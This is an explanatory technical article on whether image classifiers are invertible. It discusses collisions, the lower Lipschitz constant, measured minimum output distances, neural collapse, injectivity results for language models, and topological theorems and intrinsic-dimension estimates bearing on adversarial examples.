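# Adversarial examples and the invertibility of image classifiers with high-dimensional outputs

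## Image classifiers as maps, and four meanings of "invertible"

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of names. To choose, it computes one number for each name, which usually gives far fewer numbers than are needed to store the picture. How much information about the picture these numbers retain matters for privacy, since anyone who obtained them might be able to reconstruct a face or a medical scan. It also matters for a debate about reliability. Adversarial examples are pictures that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, and one proposed explanation assumes that classifiers are invertible, meaning roughly that the numbers determine the picture. But "invertible" has several meanings, and some are much easier to satisfy than others.

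### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used to train and test classifiers, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (airplanes, birds, cats, ships and so on), with 6,000 images per class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the file format, which stores each image as 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 each for red, green and blue, in that order, plus one byte for the label. Each pixel byte is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the distance between two images is the distance between their points.

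The classifier maps that point to ten class scores. In the simplest kind of classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) use an example picture with four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat score is 0.2×56 − 0.5×231 + 0.1×24 + 2.0×2 + 1.1 = −96.8, and a different set of weights gives a dog score of 437.9. A neural network stacks many such steps, called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and usually passes them through a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function. The last layer produces the class scores, also called logits. The output dimension is the number of logits, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

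A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In another example from the same slides, the scores are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. It then divides each result by their sum, which gives 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The label is the class with the highest probability. Here the label is wrong, because the right class has a probability of 0.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the right class falls. In this example the loss is −log 0.13, or 2.04.

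Softmax discards a little information about the scores. Adding 5 to all three multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Choosing the label then discards almost all of the remaining information.

### Collisions and pre-images

A map is injective on a set of inputs if it sends different inputs in that set to different outputs. A collision is a pair of different inputs with exactly the same output, so a map is injective on a set if it has no collisions there. A map is surjective if it reaches every point of the output space from some input, and bijective if it is both injective and surjective. Recovering an input from an output that the map has produced requires only injectivity.

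The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define pre-images at three depths of a network: all images that share a given image's activations at some hidden layer, all that share its class scores, and all that share its label. Each set contains the one before, because two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage.

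The map from images to labels is not invertible, because there are far more images than labels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images and ten labels, so a perfect classifier would give each label to exactly 6,000 images. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible arrays of CIFAR-10 size, a number with about 7,400 digits, and at least one label must cover at least a tenth of them. Classifiers need to group images this way, since one that gave every cat picture its own label would be useless for finding cats. The interesting claims about invertibility concern the class scores or the hidden layers, where the values are real numbers and counting labels cannot show whether the map is invertible.

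### Four claims and a toy map

Someone who calls a classifier invertible could be making any of these claims:

- No two images in some particular finite dataset share an output.
- No two natural images share an output, including all the photographs that nobody has taken yet.
- No two pixel arrays of any kind share an output, including arrays that look like static.
- It is possible to compute the input from the output without small errors in the output growing into large errors in the input.

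The claims about datasets, natural images and all pixel arrays are claims of injectivity on larger and larger sets. The claim about errors instead concerns how far apart outputs are, a question that applies to any of those sets.

A small example shows how the four meanings differ. Let f(a,b) = a + √2·b. It takes two numbers and returns one, so like a classifier it has fewer outputs than inputs. Suppose first that a and b must be whole numbers, and that two pairs (a,b) and (c,d) have the same output. Then a − c = √2·(d − b). If b and d differed, √2 would equal (a − c)/(d − b), a ratio of whole numbers, which is impossible because √2 is irrational. So b = d, and therefore a = c. The map is injective on pairs of whole numbers, even though it returns only one number.

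Now let a and b be any real numbers, so that the inputs fill the plane. The pairs (√2, 0) and (0, 1) both have the output √2, and the pre-image of √2 is the whole straight line through them. The map is therefore not injective on the plane, although it is injective on whole-number pairs. It is surjective on the plane, because any real number is the output when a equals that number and b = 0, but it is not surjective on whole-number pairs, since none of them gives one half.

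The 100 whole-number pairs with a and b between 0 and 9 can serve as a finite dataset, and they have 100 different outputs. The closest two outputs are 7, from (7, 0), and about 7.071, from (0, 5). The gap between them, about 0.071, is the minimum output distance of the dataset. On a finite set, this distance is greater than zero exactly when there are no collisions, but its size depends on the set. When a and b run up to 99, the 10,000 pairs still have no collisions, but the minimum output distance drops to about 0.005, between the outputs of (99, 0) and (0, 70).

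The gap keeps shrinking towards zero as the set grows. The number √2 − 1 is less than one half, so its powers shrink towards zero. Multiplying out any of these powers gives a whole number plus a whole multiple of √2. The square is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17, and the sixth power is 99 − 70√2, the gap of 0.005 just mentioned. Each higher power gives two whole-number pairs whose outputs are closer still.

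The inputs (99, 0) and (0, 70) lie 121 units apart, but their outputs both round to 99.0 at one decimal place. For anyone trying to run the map backwards, such a near-collision is nearly as bad as a collision. The lower Lipschitz constant measures the worst case in a set. It is the smallest ratio of output distance to input distance between any two different inputs. For the toy map it is about 0.008 on the set of 100 whole-number pairs and about 0.00004 on the set of 10,000. Over all whole-number pairs, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to zero, although the map is still injective.

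The comparison between whole-number pairs and natural images is loose, and it makes invertibility on natural images look easier to achieve than it is. Whole-number pairs are isolated points, whereas natural images are more like a curved surface inside the space of all arrays, because a photograph can change continuously as the light fades or the camera turns. The argument from irrational numbers does not carry over to a surface.

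Stored images have whole-number pixels, so in exact arithmetic a single well-chosen output could give each one a different value. But computers use finite precision, and ten 32-bit scores can take at most 2^320 different values. There are 2^24,576 possible CIFAR-10 arrays, so some must share the same scores whatever the weights are. The same is true for ImageNet, where the 1,000 scores have 32,000 bits in total and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has roughly 1.2 million. Most arrays that share scores would look like static, but Jacobsen and colleagues constructed some that are recognisable pictures of different things.

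### The same distinctions in current work

The choice of input set also matters in recent work on language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard type of language model almost surely gives different prompts different internal representations. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that give both the same representation form a set of measure zero, because the model is built from smooth functions. Randomly drawn starting weights fall in this set with probability zero, and training by gradient descent does not move them into it. Because there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs of them at once. They also found no two prompts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models.

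Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that results of this kind depend on the prompt set being finite, and measures distances as well as collisions. LLaMA-3 and Qwen models had no collisions at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few collisions and markedly lowered estimates of the lower Lipschitz constant, so some prompts had representations that were distinct at full precision but close together.

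Nikolaou and colleagues also recover exact prompts, given the internal state at every position in the text. Their algorithm tries each word in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first state, then moves on to the second position. This works because each state depends only on the text up to that point. An image classifier's scores generally depend on the whole picture, so a similar search could not begin by recovering one part of it.

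A network that is injective by design can still lack a stable inverse. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) studied networks made entirely of steps with an exact inverse. In their smallest example, the input is a pair of numbers, and each step keeps the first number, multiplies the second by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789 to it. Undoing a step means subtracting the constant and multiplying by 10, so undoing ten steps turns an error of one ten-billionth in the second number into an error of 1. In general, the error in the reconstructed input is at most the error in the output divided by the lower Lipschitz constant, plus any rounding error from computing the inverse.

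The failure also depends on the input images. Behrmann and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10-trained version of Glow, an image-generating model with an exact inverse. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an average error of about 0.00006. However, 37% of its reconstructions diverged to infinity on a dataset of textures, and all of them did on uniform random noise.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier's answer changes but a person's would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign that label to x + r, while keeping all pixel values within their permitted range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical search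 that penalized both the size of r and the loss for the wrong label. They altered a variety of photographs that the ImageNet network AlexNet had classified correctly, so that it labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in a stored image.

Random changes of the same size cause far fewer errors. For one small network trained on handwritten digits, deliberate changes with an average distortion of 0.065 caused an error on every image, while random noise more than four times as strong caused errors on 4.3% of images. Nearly every image has directions in which a small change causes an error, but a random change is unlikely to be in one of those directions.

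Adversarial examples and near-collisions are opposites. In a near-collision, a large change in the input barely moves the output, while in an adversarial example, a small change in the input moves the output far enough to change the label. A map can have either without the other. The toy map's output never moves more than √3 times as far as its input, so it has no sudden jumps, yet it has many near-collisions. Multiplying a number by 1,000 magnifies every small change, but its inverse is stable. Invertibility alone therefore does not produce adversarial examples, and an argument from one to the other needs another premise.

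The first question is whether having many outputs makes a classifier invertible, and in which of the four senses. The second is whether invertibility in any of those senses explains the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples, or exposes its inputs to anyone who has the scores. In the technical report *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, Badger (2023) called trained classifiers "effectively injective" over finite datasets, particularly when they are high-dimensional, and attributed adversarial examples to the mismatch between the numbers of inputs and outputs. Badger also acknowledged that these networks are not injective on all possible inputs, so the explanation has to extend a property of a finite set of images to the space around them.

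## Measured distances between the outputs of different images

Badger's case for calling trained classifiers effectively injective rests on one measurement. Badger trained classifiers on four standard image collections and looked in each for the two images whose outputs lay closest together. This minimum output distance is

d_m = min ‖O(x_i, θ) − O(x_j, θ)‖₁ over all i ≠ j in S,

where O(x, θ) is the output for image x of a network with weights θ, and S is the dataset. The subscript 1 stands for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding scores. Two images with scores (3, 1) and (2.5, 1.2) are 0.7 apart.

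Two of the collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), each contain small greyscale images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has colour photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes. Badger removed duplicate images from CIFAR-100 because identical images get identical scores from any network, which does not count as a collision.

| Dataset | Number of class scores | d_m | d_m divided by number of scores |
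|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 10 | 5.35 | 0.535 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.92 | 0.092 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |

All four distances are above zero, so none of the classifiers has a collision in its dataset. Badger also found that training raised d_m about a hundredfold, from 0.03 for an untrained classifier. Badger concluded that the trained network was two orders of magnitude more "approximately bijective" than the untrained one.

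The technical report omits much of what readers need to interpret these numbers. It gives one value per dataset, for networks with fully connected layers (in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer), and doesn't show how the values vary across training runs or architectures. It also doesn't give the typical size of the scores or the typical distance between two images' outputs, so readers can't tell whether 0.85 is large or small. It doesn't specify whether the outputs are class scores or softmax probabilities. For Fashion MNIST they must be scores, because the reported distance is greater than 2, the maximum L1 distance between two lists of probabilities that each add up to 1.

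### What random points would give

One way to judge a positive d_m is to compare it with what a network that had learned nothing would produce. Suppose N points are picked at random in an m-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. There are about N²/2 pairs, and the chance that any one pair lies within a small distance r is proportional to the volume of a ball of radius r, and therefore to r^m. The expected number of pairs within r is then of order N²·r^m. It reaches 1 when r is about N^(−2/m), which is roughly the distance between the closest pair. *Extreme values for characteristic radii of a Poisson-Voronoi tessellation* (2013) gives the same scaling for randomly scattered points, with the exact constants.

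For N = 60,000, the size of CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 3×10⁻¹⁰ for one output, 0.11 for ten outputs and 0.8 for a hundred. More outputs leave more room, so the closest points lie further apart. The distance is above zero even with a single output, so a network that assigned its scores at random would also have no collisions. The untrained network had none, with a d_m of 0.03.

Rounding is likely to give different images identical outputs only when the classifier has very few outputs. If it had a single output between 0 and 1, stored as a 32-bit number, dozens of the 1.8 billion pairs of images would round to the same value. With ten outputs, two images would have to match in all ten, and the chance of that is negligible.

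The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the number of dimensions and the type of distance. For the L1 distance, which adds up the differences in all the scores, including the constant gives about 0.27 for ten outputs and more than 14 for a hundred. These figures scale with the width of the cube. Ten random scores, each spread evenly over a range of about 3, would reproduce the MNIST and CIFAR-10 values, and a range of 20 would reproduce the Fashion MNIST value. Neither range is unusual for class scores. The agreement is only rough because real scores are neither independent nor evenly spread, but the d_m values for these three datasets are consistent with chance.

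For CIFAR-100, by contrast, a hundred random scores would reproduce the minimum distance of 0.016 only if each score stayed within a range of about 0.001, which is hardly plausible for a classifier that has learned to separate a hundred classes. If the random scores had a range of a few units, the closest pair would be thousands of times farther apart than the measured one. CIFAR-100 also has the most outputs but the smallest minimum distance, although extra dimensions should increase the distance. Among the three datasets with ten outputs, d_m varies more than sixfold. Something other than the number of outputs must therefore account for most of the variation in the table.

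The random model also gives a rough estimate of how the closest distance would shrink with more images. Cutting it to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many points with ten outputs, but only about three times as many with one. However, the model assumes that each new point is independent of the others, and photographs often are not. Two successive frames of a video can be almost the same picture, and a continuous network will then give them almost the same scores, however many scores there are. The slow decline with ten outputs therefore does not show that a classifier with many outputs would keep all photographs well apart, including those outside the dataset.

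### Near-duplicates and the scale of the scores

Near-copies are common in CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, matched every test image with its nearest neighbour in the training set by the features of a trained network, then inspected the closest pairs by eye. They found 891 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images in the training set and 104 more within the test set. In CIFAR-10 they found 286 and 39. They suggest that the difference arises because CIFAR-10 has broader classes, and it is probably easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. They did not look for duplicates within the training set, so the full collections probably contain more.

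Most of these pairs came from the same camera shot with different processing, such as a shift in colour or position. Barz and Denzler also classed some pairs in CIFAR-100, but none in CIFAR-10, as exact duplicates, which only required almost all pixels to be approximately identical. Badger does not describe how the duplicates were removed from CIFAR-100, but a filter that deletes only identical files would leave many of these pairs in place, and a single one is enough to determine d_m.

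If a near-duplicate did produce the value of 0.016, interpreting it requires knowing how far apart the two pictures were. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, if the pictures differed by one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel, the input distance would be about 0.004. The output would have moved four times as far as the input, so the network would separate the pair well. If one picture was instead a recoloured copy of the other, with each of its 3,072 values shifted by 0.05, the input distance would be about 154. The output would have moved only a ten-thousandth as far, making the pair a severe near-collision. The lower Lipschitz constant distinguishes these cases because it divides by the input distance, but Badger's report gives no input distances.

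The outputs might also fill fewer dimensions than the number of scores suggests, and the spacing depends on how many they fill. If a hundred scores depended on only three independent quantities, the exponent in the random model would be −2/3 instead of −2/100, and the formula would give about 0.0007 instead of 0.8.

The scale of the scores is another confound, particularly for the hundredfold rise. Suppose one cat picture has a cat score of 2.0 and a dog score of 1.0, and another has scores of 2.1 and 1.0. Their outputs are 0.1 apart. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten changes the scores to 20 and 10 for the first picture and 21 and 10 for the second, so the distance grows to 1.0. Both labels stay the same, and any method that can tell the pictures apart from the new scores could do so from the old ones by first multiplying them by ten.

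Training with softmax and the logarithmic loss encourages this kind of growth. In the example, softmax gives the first picture a cat probability of 0.73 before the multiplication and 0.99995 after it, so the loss falls. Some or all of the hundredfold rise could therefore come from larger scores rather than from a change in how the images are arranged relative to one another. Dividing d_m by the average size of the scores at each stage would show how much.

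### Neural collapse

Research on how trained classifiers arrange their training images gives a reason to expect relative distances to shrink. The closest pair of random points usually comes from the bulk of the distribution, as *Maximum interpoint distance of high-dimensional random vectors* (2023) notes, while outliers produce the most distant pair. A trained classifier's outputs are densest in the clusters that images of one class form, so the closest two outputs probably belong to images of the same class. Correct classification doesn't require those two outputs to be far apart.

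Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described how these clusters change late in training. The features of each class, meaning the activations of the last hidden layer, contract towards their mean, and the class means move towards equal distances from one another. They called this neural collapse. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) explains that, in the limit, all training images of a class have the same features. Since the final layer computes the class scores from the features, these images would also have the same scores, and every pair of them would be a collision. Real training stops after finitely many steps, so it can approach this limit without reaching it.

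The usual measure of the contraction, NC1, is the trace of Σ_W·Σ_B† divided by the number of classes. Σ_W describes how features spread around their own class mean, Σ_B describes how the class means spread around the overall mean, and † denotes the pseudoinverse. In effect, NC1 divides the squared spread within classes by the squared spread between them, so multiplying all the features by the same number doesn't change it.

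Such a ratio can fall while absolute distances grow. Suppose that early in training two class means are 1 unit apart and two images of the same class are 0.1 units apart. Later the means are 100 units apart and the images are 1 unit apart. The distance between the images has grown tenfold, so d_m could have grown tenfold too, but the distance between the images has shrunk from a tenth to a hundredth of the distance between the means. d_m can therefore rise even as the outputs move towards collapse.

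Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, measured NC1 on the four datasets that Badger used, also with fully connected networks. The networks had six hidden layers of 4,096 units and were trained for 300 passes through the data. During training, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, from 2.85 to 0.002 on Fashion MNIST, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. Since NC1 compares squared distances, the roughly 600-fold fall on CIFAR-10 means that typical distances within a class shrank about 25-fold relative to those between classes.

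Collapse, as measured by NC1, was strongest on CIFAR-100, where Badger's d_m is smallest. It was nearly as strong on Fashion MNIST, which ranked second but has the largest d_m. NC1 and d_m are therefore not consistently related across these datasets, which is unsurprising because NC1 averages over whole classes, d_m depends on one pair of images, and the measurements used different networks.

The distances also depend on the loss. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used a squared-error loss, which pulls the scores towards fixed targets, usually 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A network that reached zero loss would therefore give all training images of a class identical scores. The logarithmic loss has no fixed target and keeps falling as the scores grow, so absolute distances within a class can keep increasing.

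The networks in the paper did not collapse completely. On average, 24% of the layer's units on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100 gave zero for every training image of a class, so they cannot help to tell those images apart, but the remaining units still varied from image to image. The paper also reports that one kind of variability within classes rose sharply late in training, by a factor of 61 on CIFAR-10. This measure concerns the correlations between pairs of units, estimated from two random halves of a class. Correlations don't depend on the scale of the activations, so they can become more erratic even as the activations bunch together.

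Not every classifier reaches neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, found that features within a class stay substantially spread out on ImageNet, most of all in the classes that the network often gets wrong. Neural collapse is thus a strong tendency in small networks trained for a long time on easy data, but a weak one in larger-scale practice. The features may preserve much more of what distinguishes an image from others in its class for a hard ImageNet class than for handwritten digits.

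### Collision searches on language models

Researchers have examined language models for collisions more thoroughly than they have image classifiers. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed text collection. For each model, they compared the internal states at the last position of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all. They set the collision threshold at a distance of 10⁻⁶, and no pair came near it. The smallest distance in the final layer was 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.02 for Phi-4-mini.

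They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, extended each with every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and compared the results. For Gemma 3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. They searched where collisions seemed most likely, but covered only a tiny part of all possible prompts.

Like the CIFAR duplicates, the closest pairs came from very similar inputs. In both models that Nikolaou and colleagues examined this way, these inputs were almost identical pieces of computer code that typically differed only in a few line breaks at the end. The final states of one such pair in Llama-3.1-8B were 1.27 apart. Here too, the minimum distance reflects how similar the most similar inputs in the sample are.

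Distances between states also grew with depth. In GPT-2 Small, the average minimum distance between continuations of the same prompt rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the twelfth, although every layer has the same width and the estimated intrinsic dimension of the states fell from about 21 to 16. Von Strauss found the likely reason for such growth in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, whose states become larger in deeper layers. Dividing the minimum distances by the average size of the states in each layer left them roughly constant. Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch, and its normalised distances showed no systematic drift from their initial values. Badger's hundredfold rise was not normalised in this way. Image classifiers might behave differently from language models, since their training rewards merging the images of a class.

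The two studies got different results from rounding, but they rounded different things. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the models' weights to 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose states can still take any value. In Llama-3.1-8B it even increased the smallest distance, from 1.27 to 2.28 with 4-bit weights and to 6.60 with 8-bit weights. Von Strauss rounded the states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits, so that each of their numbers had only about 16 possible values, and found 1,713 colliding pairs of prompts, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was especially coarse because the largest number anywhere in a layer determined the step size for the whole layer. With 8-bit states there were no collisions.

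Von Strauss also proves how far rounding can move outputs before two of them can coincide. If the closest two outputs are a distance d apart, all the outputs stay distinct as long as each moves by less than d/2. Moving the closest two by d/2 each can make them coincide at the point halfway between them. Rounding to a grid moves each number in an output by at most half a step, so a small enough step always keeps the outputs distinct.

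The same argument works for the L1 distance and applies to Badger's measurements. Rounding m scores with step δ moves an output by at most m·δ/2, which is less than d_m/2 whenever δ is less than d_m/m. The last column of the table above gives this safe step for each dataset. Rounding to two decimal places is guaranteed to keep all the CIFAR-10 outputs distinct, while CIFAR-100 needs four places for the same guarantee. Near the value 10, 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, fifty times the safe step for CIFAR-100, so rounding to that precision might merge the closest pair.

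Besides the minimum distance, von Strauss estimated the lower Lipschitz constant by dividing the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. To limit the influence of outliers, he based the estimate on the lowest 1% of ratios among 50,000 random pairs, not the single smallest ratio. The estimate tended to shrink as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens (words or word fragments), particularly in the larger models, while the normalised minimum distances stayed fairly stable. Von Strauss takes the decrease as a sign that hard pairs get closer to being impossible to separate in practice.

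Part of the decline may come from dividing by the number of positions where the two texts differ. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position, so the divisor is close to 512, compared with about 16 for the shortest prompts. If the distance between the states stays about the same, the ratio falls about 32-fold. Changing one word at a time in long prompts and measuring how far the state moves would be a better test of sensitivity.

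### From prompts to pictures

The language-model studies report more about the distances than Badger's does, including how they change across layers, how large they are relative to the states, and which inputs produce the smallest ones. The number of comparisons is on a similar scale, since all pairs among 60,000 images come to 1.8 billion, about a third of the 5 billion in the first search by Nikolaou and colleagues. Researchers could make the same additional measurements on image classifiers with little extra work.

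The result itself is harder to carry over to image classifiers. The states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, for which the random model gives N^(−2/m) = 0.994 with 100,000 points. The number of points therefore hardly affects the spacing, and collisions between distinct prompts would be surprising even without any theory. Ten class scores leave much less room for outputs to stay apart. The natural counterpart of Llama's states is a wide hidden layer of an image network, but a search that found no collisions there would leave open whether they occur when the network reduces that layer to ten scores.

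Images can also differ by less than prompts can. Two different prompts differ by at least one whole token, and a language model's prediction of what comes next often has to change when one word does. Two images can differ by one brightness step in one pixel, a change that should not affect a classifier's output. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to vision transformers, image networks with a similar design.

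The closest existing work on vision models is a successful search for near-collisions. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, represents each image by a list of numbers called an embedding. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) describes the MMVP benchmark, which collects pairs of visibly different images whose CLIP embeddings are more similar than a chosen threshold. These are ordinary pictures of different things, unlike the near-copies that gave the smallest distances in the language models, so they show that a vision model can place clearly different images close together even when its output has hundreds of dimensions. A similarity threshold cannot establish that two outputs are exactly equal. *Certified Interface Aliases* does report exact collisions, but they arise before the picture reaches the network, when software shrinks it to the required size.

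## What theorems say about the number of outputs

A search can rule out collisions only among the inputs it compares. Theorems can show whether collisions exist in a whole set of inputs, and the answer depends on the set. A classifier with ten scores must have collisions among all real-valued images, but in exact arithmetic a single score can take a different value for every image that a computer can store at a given size.

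### All real-valued images

If pixel values can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that no continuous classifier with fewer scores than pixel values is injective. The simplest case of the theorem is that, at any moment, some two opposite points on the equator have exactly the same temperature. As you walk halfway round the equator, the temperature where you stand minus the temperature at the opposite point changes continuously, and it ends with its sign flipped because the two points have swapped. The difference must therefore be zero somewhere along the way. In general, for any n continuous quantities on the surface of a ball in n + 1 dimensions, there is a pair of opposite points where all n quantities agree.

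To apply this to CIFAR-10, we can vary any eleven of an image's 3,072 colour values that are not at their minimum or maximum, and hold the rest fixed. The settings of those eleven values at a small distance r from the original form the surface of an 11-dimensional ball. The classifier assigns ten scores to each setting, so at least one pair of opposite settings has exactly the same ten scores. These two images are 2r apart, and r can be arbitrarily small. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 scores, varying 1,001 of the 150,528 colour values is enough.

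No choice of weights avoids these collisions, because the argument assumes only continuity. A discontinuous map can combine any number of real numbers into one and still give different inputs different outputs. One such map interleaves digits, so 0.13 and 0.72 become 0.1732. Changing one input from 0.4999 to 0.5000 then changes the output by about 0.09. Networks built from standard layers are continuous, so they can't make such jumps. The theorem also applies to any hidden layer with fewer than 3,072 activations, and images that collide there also collide in every later layer. It does not apply to layers with 3,072 or more activations.

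Collisions between nearly identical images are harmless to a classifier, but the pre-image of an output under a smooth map, meaning the set of all images that produce it, is usually far larger than a pair. For a linear map, each score fixes one weighted sum of the pixel values, so ten independent scores remove ten of the 3,072 degrees of freedom and leave a flat pre-image of dimension 3,062. A smooth map is approximately linear near any point, and for almost every output it reaches, the pre-image is a curved surface of the same dimension. For ImageNet, the dimension is 149,528.

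A pre-image can have high dimension and still be small in extent. For example, the points where x² + y² = 0.0001 form a one-dimensional curve, but that curve is a circle of radius only 0.01. The theorems therefore do not establish whether visibly different pictures have the same scores.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class with a probability above 0.9. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was confident enough, and measured how widely the results spread. They used the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals n if the variance is spread evenly over n directions. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network's set, and only about 10 for real photographs of a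 single class. The first figure happens to be close to 3,062 but measures something else. The set includes many different score vectors, and it contains a small ball around each of its interior points, so its true dimension is the full 3,072. The searches also began from independent noise, which may account for part of the spread.

### Natural images

If natural images form a set of intrinsic dimension k, the number of outputs should be compared with k instead of 3,072. Hassler Whitney proved in 1936 that a generic smooth map from a compact (closed and bounded) k-dimensional surface is injective if it has at least 2k + 1 outputs. In 1991, Tim Sauer, James Yorke and Martin Casdagli extended the result to compact sets that need not be smooth. They also gave "generic" a concrete meaning by proving that if a small random linear map is added to any smooth map with more than 2k outputs, the sum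 is injective on the set with probability one.

The factor of two comes from counting pairs. Choosing two images from a k-dimensional set involves 2k free quantities, and requiring their m scores to match imposes m conditions. That leaves a family of colliding pairs with dimension 2k − m, or typically none if m is greater than 2k. A loop of string illustrates the case k = 1. If the string crosses itself on a table, a small sideways nudge moves the crossing without removing it, but lifting one strand into the third dimension removes it.

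If k is 20, the theorem requires 41 outputs. With only ten, a dimension count suggests that the colliding pairs form a 30-dimensional family. If the set contains a smooth 20-dimensional patch, no continuous map to ten outputs can be injective, because the Borsuk–Ulam argument needs only eleven dimensions. With 20 to 40 outputs, an injective map may exist, but a generic map need not be injective. The 100 scores of a CIFAR-100 classifier and the 1,000 of an ImageNet classifier are both well above 41.

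### How many dimensions images have

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. In k dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like r^k. When k is large, most neighbours therefore lie close to the outer edge, at nearly the same distance. If T_j is the distance to an image's j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from the n nearest is

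(n − 1) / [ln(T_n/T_1) + ln(T_n/T_2) + … + ln(T_n/T_{n−1})].

Three neighbours at distances 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give an estimate of 2/0.157, or about 13. Pope and colleagues combined the estimates from all images by averaging their reciprocals. The ranges below come from using 3 to 20 neighbours.

| Dataset | Number of class scores | Estimated k | Outputs needed for the guarantee, 2k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
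| MNIST | 10 | 7–13 | 15–27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 13–26 | 27–53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 11–23 | 23–47 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 26–43 | 53–87 |

On these figures, classifiers for both ten-class datasets have too few scores for the guarantee to apply. For CIFAR-10, even the lowest estimate exceeds the number of scores, so some different natural images would certainly get identical scores.

Near-copies may have lowered some dimension estimates. If the nearest neighbour in the example above were a near-copy at distance 0.1, the estimate would fall from 13 to 0.85. CIFAR-100 has many more near-copies than CIFAR-10, which might help explain why its estimated dimension is slightly lower.

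Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial pictures of dogs made with BigGAN, a program that turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. They let only ten of the numbers vary, so the set of pictures had at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled at around ten. This does not show that the method would work for a set with a hundred dimensions, and other work suggests that neighbour-based methods can miss most of the dimensions in a set.

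*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) tested two such methods on artificial datasets with 900 dimensions. Neither was the method that Pope and colleagues used. The average errors were about 825 and 891, and the second corresponds to an estimate of around 9. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) identified one cause of underestimation that is likely to affect photographs. The researchers generated points with 70 dimensions and varied their overall amplitude, much as contrast varies between pictures. A leading estimator gave 22.8 for these points, and 71.9 after the researchers divided out the amplitudes.

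Some methods use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, instead of neighbours. Close to the set of real images, the model's corrections point straight back towards it. Subtracting the number of independent directions in these corrections from the number of pixel values gives an estimate of k. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimated 97 dimensions for MNIST this way, at least seven times the figure in the table. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites separate estimates for individual digits, with 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

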